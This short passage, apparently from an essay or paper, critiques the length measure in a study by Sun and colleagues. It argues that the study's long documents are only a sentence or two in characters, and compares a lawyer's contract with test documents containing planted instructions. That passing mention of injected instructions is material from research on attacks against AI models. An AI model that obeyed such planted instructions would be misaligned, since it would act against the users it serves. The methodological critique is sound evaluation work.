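The figure of 350 tokens is an estimate, because Sun and colleagues report an average length of 1,409 for their longest pairs of documents without naming the unit. Their example sentences match the reported averages only if the unit is characters. They therefore found that explanations get worse with length by comparing texts of a sentence or two with texts of less than a page. The lawyer's contract is more than 12 times as long as the documents with planted instructions and more than 500 times as long as the longest pairs.
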